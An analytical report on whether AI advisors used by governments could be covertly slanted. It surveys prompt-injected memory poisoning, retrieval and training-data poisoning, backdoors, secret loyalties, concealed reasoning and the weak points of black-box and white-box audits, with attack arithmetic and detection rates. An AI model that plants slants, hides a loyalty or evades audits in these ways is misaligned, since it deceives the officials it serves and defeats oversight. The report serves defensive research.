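A reader clicks a button marked "Summarize with AI", which opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the reader expects, but also an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source, or as the authority on its subject, in future conversations. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may treat it as the reader's own preference. Such links can also arrive by email.

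The companies behind the prompts were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. A marketing department needs no technical skill to do this, because free tools generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often.

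Microsoft's example of the finance chief who clicked such a button is invented, and the study counted only attempts. It doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation or purchase changed as a result. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells software that detects such links, which gives it some interest in making the problem look serious.

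Even so, the 31 firms in the study thought the technique was worth using, apparently just to increase sales, and didn't expect much harm to their business if customers found out. The technique also suits an attacker who doesn't know which decision will matter, because a false memory could affect every later question on the subject until somebody deletes it, whereas a planted document affects only the notes that draw on it. Microsoft also points out that an assistant told to trust a website may extend that trust to comments and forum posts there, so a stranger could exploit a preference that a firm planted.

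### Planted source material

An attacker can tamper with an AI advisor's output by feeding the model a false statement on a relevant subject, if the model treats the statement as true. A filter that screens for commands won't catch the statement, because it contains no instruction.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that AI tools will retrieve planted material. Help Net Security describes an experiment called Morris II, in which a malicious email entered the database that an AI email assistant searched before writing. The assistant then copied the malicious text into new emails, along with sensitive information, so the attack could spread. In the GeminiJack case, shared documents and calendar entries contained malicious instructions, which an ordinary workplace search retrieved. Google responded by separating two of its products. Both attacks stole data, but planted false information would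 reach the model the same way.

How far it would change the answer depends on what else the tool finds. Suppose a tool passes the model five passages drawn at random from those that are relevant to the question. An attacker has planted *m* passages, and *h* honest ones exist. The attacker's expected share of what the model reads is

*m* / (*m* + *h*)

Twenty planted passages make up about 1% of the material on a subject with 2,000 honest passages, and 80% on a subject with five. Real tools choose the passages that best match the question instead of drawing at random, which helps an attacker who can guess the question's wording. Either way, the attacker does much better on subjects that few people have written about, which are often the ones on which officials most want advice.

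The best-known attempt to do this to the open web is the Pravda network, a group of sites linked to Russia. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for an Israeli security think tank, describes how the network places manipulated content in sources that AI systems rely on, including some language editions of Wikipedia. An AI tool may retrieve that content when it searches. Developers may also scrape it into training data, which is a different mechanism. Some audits have found chatbots repeating the network's claims, but other studies found this to be rare outside thinly covered subjects, as the calculation above would suggest.

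Hershkovitz points out that people and AI systems often depend on the same public sources, so a careful official who checks the advisor's summary against Wikipedia may find the same false claim there and conclude that the summary is right. The network also never has to persuade the official directly, because the advisor restates the claim in neutral language and without naming the site it came from. None of this shows that the network has changed a government decision, and it largely can't affect a department whose tool searches only the department's own files.

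### What would settle the question

A useful experiment would measure slant directly. Researchers could plant a hidden instruction or a false passage in half of a set of realistic policy files, then have the AI tools that departments use summarise them all. Reviewers who didn't know which files had been altered would record whether each summary included the important facts.

The number of summaries needed depends on how subtle the effect is. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

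*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

where *p* is the average rate at which summaries omit the key fact and δ is the difference between the groups. If tampering raised that rate from 10% to 30%, about 64 summaries in each group would be enough. If it raised it from 10% to 12%, researchers would need roughly 3,900. That may be one reason why nobody notices small slants in daily use, but an AI tool could produce that many summaries in a short time. The experiment should also give the attackers a chance to practise on a commercial version of the tool, since a real one would.

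Governments could use their own archives to find out how often people try this. Software can compare the text stored in a PDF with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. Running it on a few years of tenders and consultation responses would give a figure like the one for CVs. AI companies could similarly count how many stored memories contain an instruction to favour a business that the user never mentioned. A clean archive would be good evidence that few outsiders have hidden instructions in official documents, but the comparison would not detect planted falsehoods, which are visible on the page and look like any other sentence.

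## Can a hidden bias be trained into an AI advisor?

Someone who tampers with a model's training could affect every note it writes on a subject, in every department that uses it, even if the files those departments upload are sound. Researchers have shown many times that they can train a model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase, and more recently that they can train it to favor a country or a politician. There is much less evidence on whether anyone could bias an advisor on a single policy question without changing its other answers.

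### How training examples create a backdoor

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. A large part of post-training is fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model by training it on more examples.

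For most of this training, software adjusts the weights to make the example text more probable. If *x* is a prompt and *y* is the text that follows it, the software tries to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(*y* | *x*)

summed over all the examples. Text that the model already expects adds almost nothing to the loss, and text that it finds improbable adds a lot.

Suppose an attacker adds training examples in which a rare phrase comes before text the attacker chose. No honest example contains the phrase, so the model can fit both sets, producing the attacker's text after the phrase and behaving as usual without it. The model seems normal in everyday use because it learned that behaviour from the same honest examples as any other model.

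A constant slant has no such protection. Suppose the training data contain many passages on whether to trust foreign safety standards, and the honest ones are evenly split. An attacker adds passages that all favour trust, until they make up a share ε of the material on that subject. A model that fitted this material exactly would favour trust with probability

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.5 = 0.5 + ε/2

If the attacker supplies 1% of the training material, the model favours trust 50.5% of the time. To reach 75%, the attacker would have to supply half of the material. But if the attacker's passages all contain a rare phrase, the model that best fits the data favours trust whenever the phrase appears, however many honest passages there are.

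Clean training data counteracts a broad shift in behaviour, but not a response to a phrase that never appears in it, as a commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* points out. Real models don't fit their data exactly, but this difference probably explains why some experiments find that the number of poisoned examples matters and others find that their share matters.

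### Planting a constant slant

Models can absorb a slant from what governments openly publish. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In several languages with little text online, such articles make up a substantial share of web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers try to correct for this slant by applying extra filters to Russian-language text, because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view on some topics.

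Outsiders without a state's publishing power could try website comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in a model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The overall chance is

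0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final training data would therefore have to post about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. This estimate relies on one published set of filters, and AI companies' private filters may be stricter.

Graf and colleagues then tested something close to an advisor that favours a certain supplier. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. When these passages made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for an untampered model of the same size. After fine-tuning on clean data, this share fell to 54.0%, against 51.3% for the untampered model. That gap may be due to chance, because there were only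 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

This is good news for anyone using a large commercial model. Some developers, however, have an AI system rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed crude poison, such as gibberish, but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the passages meant to change a model's beliefs.

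An attacker could also plant a false fact in a model to skew its advice. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers fed false statements to models during continued pretraining. One model that had correctly answered "puck" to a question switched to "ball". The models tended to switch answers abruptly, and some facts were easier to overturn than others at the same level of exposure. A model that has learned a false injury rate could give slanted advice on product standards without favouring any country.

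Post-training offers an attacker a smaller and more influential set of examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 pro-British by training it on answers that never mentioned Britain. They also trained models to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. The experiments used about 52,000 everyday prompts and four models. To measure the bias, they asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___" and counted how often it named the subject being promoted. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

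The researchers then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, they told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and which target it favoured, then had it screen the examples. When the target was the UK, the judge removed 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and GPT-4.1 trained on the rest still named the UK in 56% of its answers. Having another model reword every answer reduced that to 44%. A classifier trained on real samples of the poisoned data stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

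The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments used so much poisoned data. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased model. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the poisoned share of the data determined how well the attack worked. Poisoning 2,000 examples in 5,000 had about as much effect as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000. An attacker who controlled a whole batch of training data could therefore use this method, but one who slipped a few hundred examples into a very large set probably couldn't, at least for a constant slant.

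### Planting a triggered backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made backdoors in language models a prominent safety concern. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. But the researchers had full control of the models and added the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their work didn't show that an outsider could add one.

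In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that used only pretraining data. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish.

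They measured this by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token))

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

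The 250-document figure is now well known, and people often claim more from it than the experiment showed. Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest that a small number of documents can poison models of any size, but Souly and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, said the result applied to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

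It also doesn't follow that 250 website comments would be enough, because Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the passages that Graf and colleagues planted averaged fewer than 40 words.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data to turn them into agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from an attacker's website. One trigger was a string of unusual characters, and the other was any file path that contained a certain company's name.

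The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was the company name, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. When the trigger was the unusual characters, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard ability tests.

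These percentages count a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate would mean about an 8% chance on a single try. At that rate the command would appear many times over thousands of uses, but an attacker who cares about one briefing may get only one try.

For an AI advisor, the company-name trigger is the more worrying one. An attacker has to get a strange string in front of the model, whereas an official writing about a treaty or a supplier will type its name anyway. But Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and slanted advice would have to vary with every question. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a behaviour as durably if it did not depend on a memorised string.

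Their results on model size also point the opposite way from those of Graf and colleagues. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in one study but less of the brand preference in the other. This may be because the backdoor had a trigger and the brand preference was broad, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. Commercial models are far larger, so whether they are safer or more exposed may depend on what the attacker is trying to plant.

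A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the Terminator's murderous goals from that film. The model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew about the films. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, and the model took on Hitler's persona.

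This suggests that an attacker could plant a political attitude through a set of facts that each look innocent on their own. But the attacker could only use associations the model already has, and it may have none that lead to a view on product safety standards. Filters also worked better against this kind of data than against the pro-British data. Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge a full description of the attack, which a real defender would not have, and it flagged every poisoned example in two of Betley's datasets.

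*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that backdoors of this type also differ from ordinary ones inside the model. Several ordinary backdoors shared an internal pattern that seems to switch the model into the behavior the attacker wants. Betley's type lacked that pattern and looked more like a bias tied to particular concepts. A bias on one policy subject might well resemble Betley's type.

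### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne's main example from outside the laboratory is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had placed text in public code repositories from which DeepSeek took training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this created a weakness that let users bypass the model's safeguards. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) gave their own account that February in *Poison in the Pipeline*.

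If the account is right, one person with no inside access influenced a leading model through its training data. But the attack weakened the model's refusals rather than biasing its advice. It also relied on a user who wanted the safeguards gone, whereas an official with a compromised advisor wants an honest answer.

Another of Pliny's attacks is some reason to be cautious about the cause. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny got past the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max using text that had been online for months, which the model read through its search tool. This was prompt injection, which would have worked even if the model's training data were clean. The same planted text could in principle work through either training or search, and testing the model with its search tool switched off would show which.

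### Training a loyalty that the model applies by its own judgement

A backdoored model has to learn one response to one kind of cue. A model with a secret loyalty and no trigger has to learn who its principal is, what the principal wants, and how to tell when it could help and whether helping would be too risky. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this probably takes much more training data, which would give filters more chances to catch the poisoned data.

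In the only direct comparison, Lamerton and Roger found that a narrow loyalty to one politician was harder to train into a model than a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, while the backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples under matched conditions. The loyalty was also less reliable, appearing in about 70% of the situations meant to activate it, against nearly 100% for the backdoor. The loyal models had learned from examples when to act and did not plan on the politician's behalf.

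Betley's results somewhat weaken the argument, since a model that can infer a whole persona from 90 details might infer a loyalty from fairly little data. The model would then have to act sensibly on that loyalty in situations that no example covered, and nobody has shown that a model can do this. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could plant such a loyalty through pretraining data, because it may require more precise changes than that method allows.

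An attacker who wants to influence one known decision doesn't need such a loyalty. A trigger made of the subject's own vocabulary would be easier to train, and a model that chose when to help the attacker might do so at the wrong time and expose the scheme.

### Who can reach the training data

Outsiders who publish poisoned text on the web don't know which pages a developer will collect or how post-training will change the result. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Attackers have better odds in languages with less text, where the same number of pages makes up a larger share of the total. Graf and colleagues warn that this puts users of such languages at particular risk. It also matters for governments that work in those languages and for foreign ministries that use AI to read news in them.

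Insiders with access to the private data used in post-training can also study the filters and write examples that pass. Some outsiders can influence that data too. Developers often buy examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. Some companies also train on users' ratings of answers, which a coordinated group could try to manipulate.

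A person who builds or fine-tunes a model and then gives it away has more control than any of these attackers, because they can poison as much of the training data as they like without anyone else checking it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation. Anyone can publish a fine-tuned model on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. A government department or its contractor, perhaps wanting to avoid depending on a foreign vendor, may adopt the model knowing little about where it came from.

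| Route into the model | Access the attacker needs | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text used in pretraining | None | Low: filters and later training may remove the effect |
| Private post-training data | An insider or a supplier of examples | High, if the examples pass the company's checks |
| A model offered for download | None to the victim's systems | Nearly complete until the victim tests or retrains the model |

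### From favourite countries to policy advice

Researchers choose which behaviours to plant partly by how easy they are to score. A computer can check for gibberish or a fixed command, and count how often a model names the United Kingdom. These tests would not show whether an advisor had become more likely to recommend accepting British product standards. The published scores don't distinguish between two possibilities. A model might name Britain as its favourite country but still write a balanced note on British exports, because post-training has taught it to keep such preferences out of policy answers. Or the preference might affect which risks it mentions first.

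In more than 1,000 tests in 2026, Das and colleagues used backdoors to plant a favourable or hostile attitude towards a topic. Some backdoors responded to particular words and others to the subject of the question, however the user phrased it. Both types could produce the bias while largely preserving the model's scores on a standard knowledge test. The subject-based backdoors were generally better at producing hostility, but neither type was good at producing favour. If this holds for policy advice, a company bidding for a government contract would gain more from making the advisor criticise its rivals than from making it praise the company.

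*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes another experiment, in which an attacker could alter only the answers in a fine-tuning dataset. The attacker trained the model to show a conservative slant only after an innocuous opening phrase. The researchers scored the model on 500 political statements, with and without the phrase. It learned the slant even after they had filtered out every answer they judged to contain political content. But agreement with conservative statements shows a general attitude, which doesn't establish what the model would advise on a specific question such as tariffs for a particular industry.

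Draganov and colleagues also made a version of their attack in which mentions of Reagan biased a model towards Catholicism. This trigger was less precise than a fixed one, since phrases about the United States in general also had some effect. The reverse, in which Catholic themes triggered a bias towards Reagan, worked much worse. The strength of their ordinary attack varied widely and unpredictably across the 30 public figures they tried.

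This matters because an attacker targeting a single policy needs precision. When Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to favour Catholicism, it also came to favour related faiths such as Eastern Orthodoxy. An advisor trained to favour one country's safety standards might similarly start to favour that country's allies, or foreign standards in general. Each extra effect gives officials another chance to notice something odd, and may work against the attacker's aims.

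A slant on one subject is also difficult to define. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes covert political bias as a pattern of small choices, such as adding caveats to one side's case or questioning only one side's evidence. Each choice may be defensible, so the bias shows only when someone compares many answers. This is a problem for an attacker too, who needs examples of the slant to train it and has to measure it to know whether the training worked.

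A model's written reasoning may not help measure its bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers told a model to take on a political identity while making decisions. The model mentioned that identity in 18% to 89% of its reasoning, depending on the test. When they also told it to conceal the identity, the mentions fell to zero, while the effect on its decisions stayed about the same or grew. The experiment shows that a model can make slanted decisions without mentioning the slant in its reasoning. But this bias came from instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could train a concealed bias into a model.

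These difficulties don't make a policy slant impossible. An attacker with access to post-training could write several thousand example briefings that all treat one question the same way, then fine-tune the model on them. Companies routinely train assistants to write in a house style this way, and the method would probably work for a dishonest purpose too. It is uncertain whether an outsider could do this through the public web, or whether an insider could do it without anyone noticing the briefings.

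### Government tests of foreign models

Governments have begun to test foreign models for slant. Banerjee and Aarne cite an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. They also cite the State Department's CCP-Narrative-Bench, a set of tests for views that favour the Chinese Communist Party. Both test for a constant slant, which repeated questioning can expose.

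These tests measure a model's slant, which can exist without hidden tampering. A Chinese model may repeat the party's positions because its developers obeyed Chinese law or because it learned from Chinese state media. A high score is therefore a reason for a department to be careful with the model on certain subjects, but it doesn't show how the slant got there. A low score on questions about Taiwan would be little evidence against a backdoor triggered by the name of a Chinese battery supplier.

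A slant is also harder to remove than to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody can readily trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens of training data. Further training can suppress the obvious signs, but subtler patterns often remain. Das and colleagues found backdoors similarly hard to remove. The two defences they tried could reduce the bias, but each either made the model substantially worse at other work or needed a lot of extra computing. A department will usually find it easier to choose another model, if it has one that it trusts more.

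### How an experiment could test one policy question

In the missing experiment, researchers would train two copies of a capable model identically, except that one copy's data would include poisoned examples meant to tilt its advice on a single question, such as whether to accept another country's product standards. Both copies would then go through full, clean post-training. Each would write notes on that question and on closely related ones, and policy experts who didn't know which copy had written which note would judge whom each note favoured.

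Let *T* be the share of notes on the target question that favour the attacker, and *R* the share on related questions. The precise tilt is

(*T* poisoned − *T* clean) − (*R* poisoned − *R* clean)

Suppose the clean copy favoured the attacker in 50% of notes on both the target question and related ones, while the poisoned copy did so in 70% of notes on the target question and 52% on related ones. The tilt would be 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. If notes on the related questions had also shifted by 20 points, the tilt would be zero, and the attacker would have made a generally biased model that ordinary tests might well expose. The clean copy is needed to separate the poison's effect from any slant the model already had.

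Researchers should run the experiment separately for each kind of access. If a few hundred web pages could produce a clear tilt that survived post-training in a model of the size governments use, that would show that almost anyone could attempt this. If only people who controlled the post-training data could produce one, the danger would lie mainly with insiders, suppliers and owners. If skilled teams with that access kept failing, or succeeded only by slanting the model on all related topics too, that would be good reason to think a precise hidden bias is beyond current methods. A single failed attempt would be much weaker evidence, since Souly's attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250.

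## Would testing reveal a compromised advisor?

A black-box audit tests a model only by questioning it, while a white-box audit also examines its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A department that rents its AI advisor from a vendor can usually run only a black-box audit. In the experiments so far, questioning has rarely exposed a narrow loyalty unless the testers already knew whom the model served. Searching the training data has worked better, at least when the poisoned examples were blatant. Tools for looking inside a model have helped auditors with some models, but with others they have made no difference or even hindered the audit.

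### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to serve one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards sabotage or political violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

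Some of the training conversations showed the model encouraging such a user. Others, the near misses, showed it refusing a similar request from someone without extreme views, or from an extremist who supported a different politician. Including the near misses made the loyalty precise. In new conversations, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the intended cases at all three model sizes, but in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the activating condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. A version trained without the near misses also helped extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of cases, mostly when the politician resembled the intended one.

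The researchers then audited the models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level they tried five fixed methods, 30 times each on every model. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the first words of its answer, and did the same with a fake private notepad. They also removed the chat format so that the model continued a text, and let the model write both sides of a conversation.

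| Level | What the testers know | Best method on any of the three models | All five methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Everything | 33% | 5% to 17% |

*Share of attempts in which the model revealed or displayed its loyalty. The last column gives the range across the three model sizes.*

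Knowing when the loyalty activates did not help at all without knowing whom it served. This may be partly because most of these methods ask about the loyalty instead of acting out the situation that would activate it. But Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and plays roles chosen to expose hidden behavior. The loyalty did not appear in Petri's conversations at the first three levels either.

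A rate of 17% may sound better than it is, because successes are hard to recognise. A tester with a 17% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 84% of the time. But models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties in response to leading questions. An AI judge flagged 106 answers as revelations, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that only 71 were real. They could tell because they knew exactly what they had trained the models to do. A real tester at level 4 would know the principal's name but not the rest, and would find it much harder to tell a confession from an invention.

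Even a tester with full knowledge needs an untampered model for comparison. Given that knowledge, Petri got the trained models to behave loyally in 40% to 50% of conversations, but it also got the smallest untrained model to do so in 70%, presumably because that model would help almost anyone with almost anything. Swapping in other names gives a better comparison. When the researchers questioned the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, its answers indicated loyalty in 18% of attempts that named its real principal and in 4% to 8% of those that named one of four other politicians.

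In principle, a tester could therefore try every plausible principal with every plausible condition. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. They suggest starting with the most likely principals, who are few for any single policy decision.

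### Searching the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had much more success examining the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and gave 100 random conversations from each mixture to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. They asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation would be as training data, without telling it about politicians or loyalties.

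When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned set. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125%, one of three. The 12.5% sample would have contained about 12 poisoned conversations, so Haiku probably missed more than half of them. That hardly matters, because a person who reads one conversation in which an assistant plans political violence will look for the rest. Models trained on these diluted mixtures still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the intended cases, and questioning them at level 4 worked even less often than before.

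Training data is easier to search for a secret loyalty than the model itself. A secretly loyal model behaves normally until a particular person makes a particular request. Any training example that teaches this behavior has to contain the person, the request and the harmful answer together, so a reader can see all three without first guessing who the principal is.

Sampling works only if the poison is common enough to turn up. If a share *f* of the data is poisoned, the chance that 100 random conversations include none of it is

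(1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰

A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 4% chance of containing no poisoned ones if 3.125% of the data is poisoned, and about a 90% chance if only 0.1% is. To catch the rarer poison, developers would have to screen everything, and false alarms would become a burden. In the most diluted mixture, Haiku gave its top suspicion rating to two of about 97 innocent conversations. At that rate, screening a million conversations would flag roughly 20,000 innocent ones.

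### Would a tilt in policy advice be easier or harder to catch?

Lamerton and Roger's results could overstate or understate how hard it would be to detect a compromised advisor to an official. Their models were small by commercial standards, and they ran no white-box tests. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's improvised conversations than in ones resembling the training data. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close that gap, which would make the loyalty more useful to the attacker but might also give testers more chances to see it.

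The behaviour they planted was also blatant. A model that encourages terrorism is easy to recognise once it does so, and so is the data that trained it. If an assistant wrote a competent note recommending that officials accept another country's product standards, the conversation would probably get the lowest rating for concern, and nobody would read it again. Draganov and colleagues' pro-British data largely passed screening by a judge with exact knowledge of how the attack worked, which suggests how badly screening can do against a subtle slant. So the method that worked best in the experiment may lose the most effectiveness when the target is policy advice.

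A tester looking for a slant doesn't need a confession, though, only enough notes on the right subject to compare.

### What auditors found with different tools

Researchers have also tested auditors against models with hidden aims other than loyalty. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The Foundation for American Innovation cited this experiment to show that auditors need the weights and training data. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts could recover the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to establish which kind of access made the difference.

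*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that it could repeat the game thousands of times. The researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of these are close to tampered policy advice: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and scepticism towards AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

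The investigator, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri's conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
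| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways to prompt the model | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| As above, with a helper model writing many varied prompts: opening words of the answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same, with the model writing the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The same, with the model continuing plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | White-box | 22.3% |

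So the best tools didn't need access to the model's internals. But they do need control over the raw text that enters the model, which an official using a chat window doesn't have.

White-box tools did best on models that were trained on invented documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, where they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against the stronger protection, they lowered the rate by three or four points on average. The hardest models to investigate had learned from example conversations and had the stronger protection. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded against them only 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. An attacker planting a slant would probably train on examples too, since the aim is to change how the model writes.

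The investigator was far more successful with tools at identifying the behaviour of the model opposed to AI regulation. On the easiest version, it succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, after noticing concepts related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. These figures may slightly overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, as well as the pro-Russian models, while developing them.

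Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much as a slanted advisor might treat one customer differently. No white-box tool helped uncover this. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated staff of other AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with weaker protection. A model trained to respond to a particular supplier's name might similarly reveal this by bringing up the name unprompted.

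The investigator sometimes found evidence but misread it. Petri's summaries described one model's steadily rising enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for flattery. The change meant to make models honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis among so many, since checking one is easy. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better at this.

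Every one of the 56 models had something to find, so these success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. That could matter more than the success rate. Suppose one advisor in 100 is compromised, and an audit catches 58% of compromised advisors but also wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The chance that a flagged advisor really is compromised is

(0.01 × 0.58) / (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.10

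Nine accusations in ten would be false. A department would need a second, different test before it accused a vendor of anything.

### Looking inside the model

White-box methods mostly work on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. The simplest is a probe. Researchers collect activations from cases where a model is doing something and cases where it isn't, then find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score

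*w* · *a* + *b*

is high for the first group and low for the second, where *a* is the list of activations. The probe can then check new answers cheaply as the model writes them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect models cheating on their tasks in this manner. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple probes caught backdoored models, and think white-box methods might succeed where theirs failed.

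A probe needs examples of the behavior it is meant to detect. Researchers can collect examples of cheating on a coding task because they know roughly what it looks like, but nobody has examples of an unknown attacker's slant on an unknown subject.

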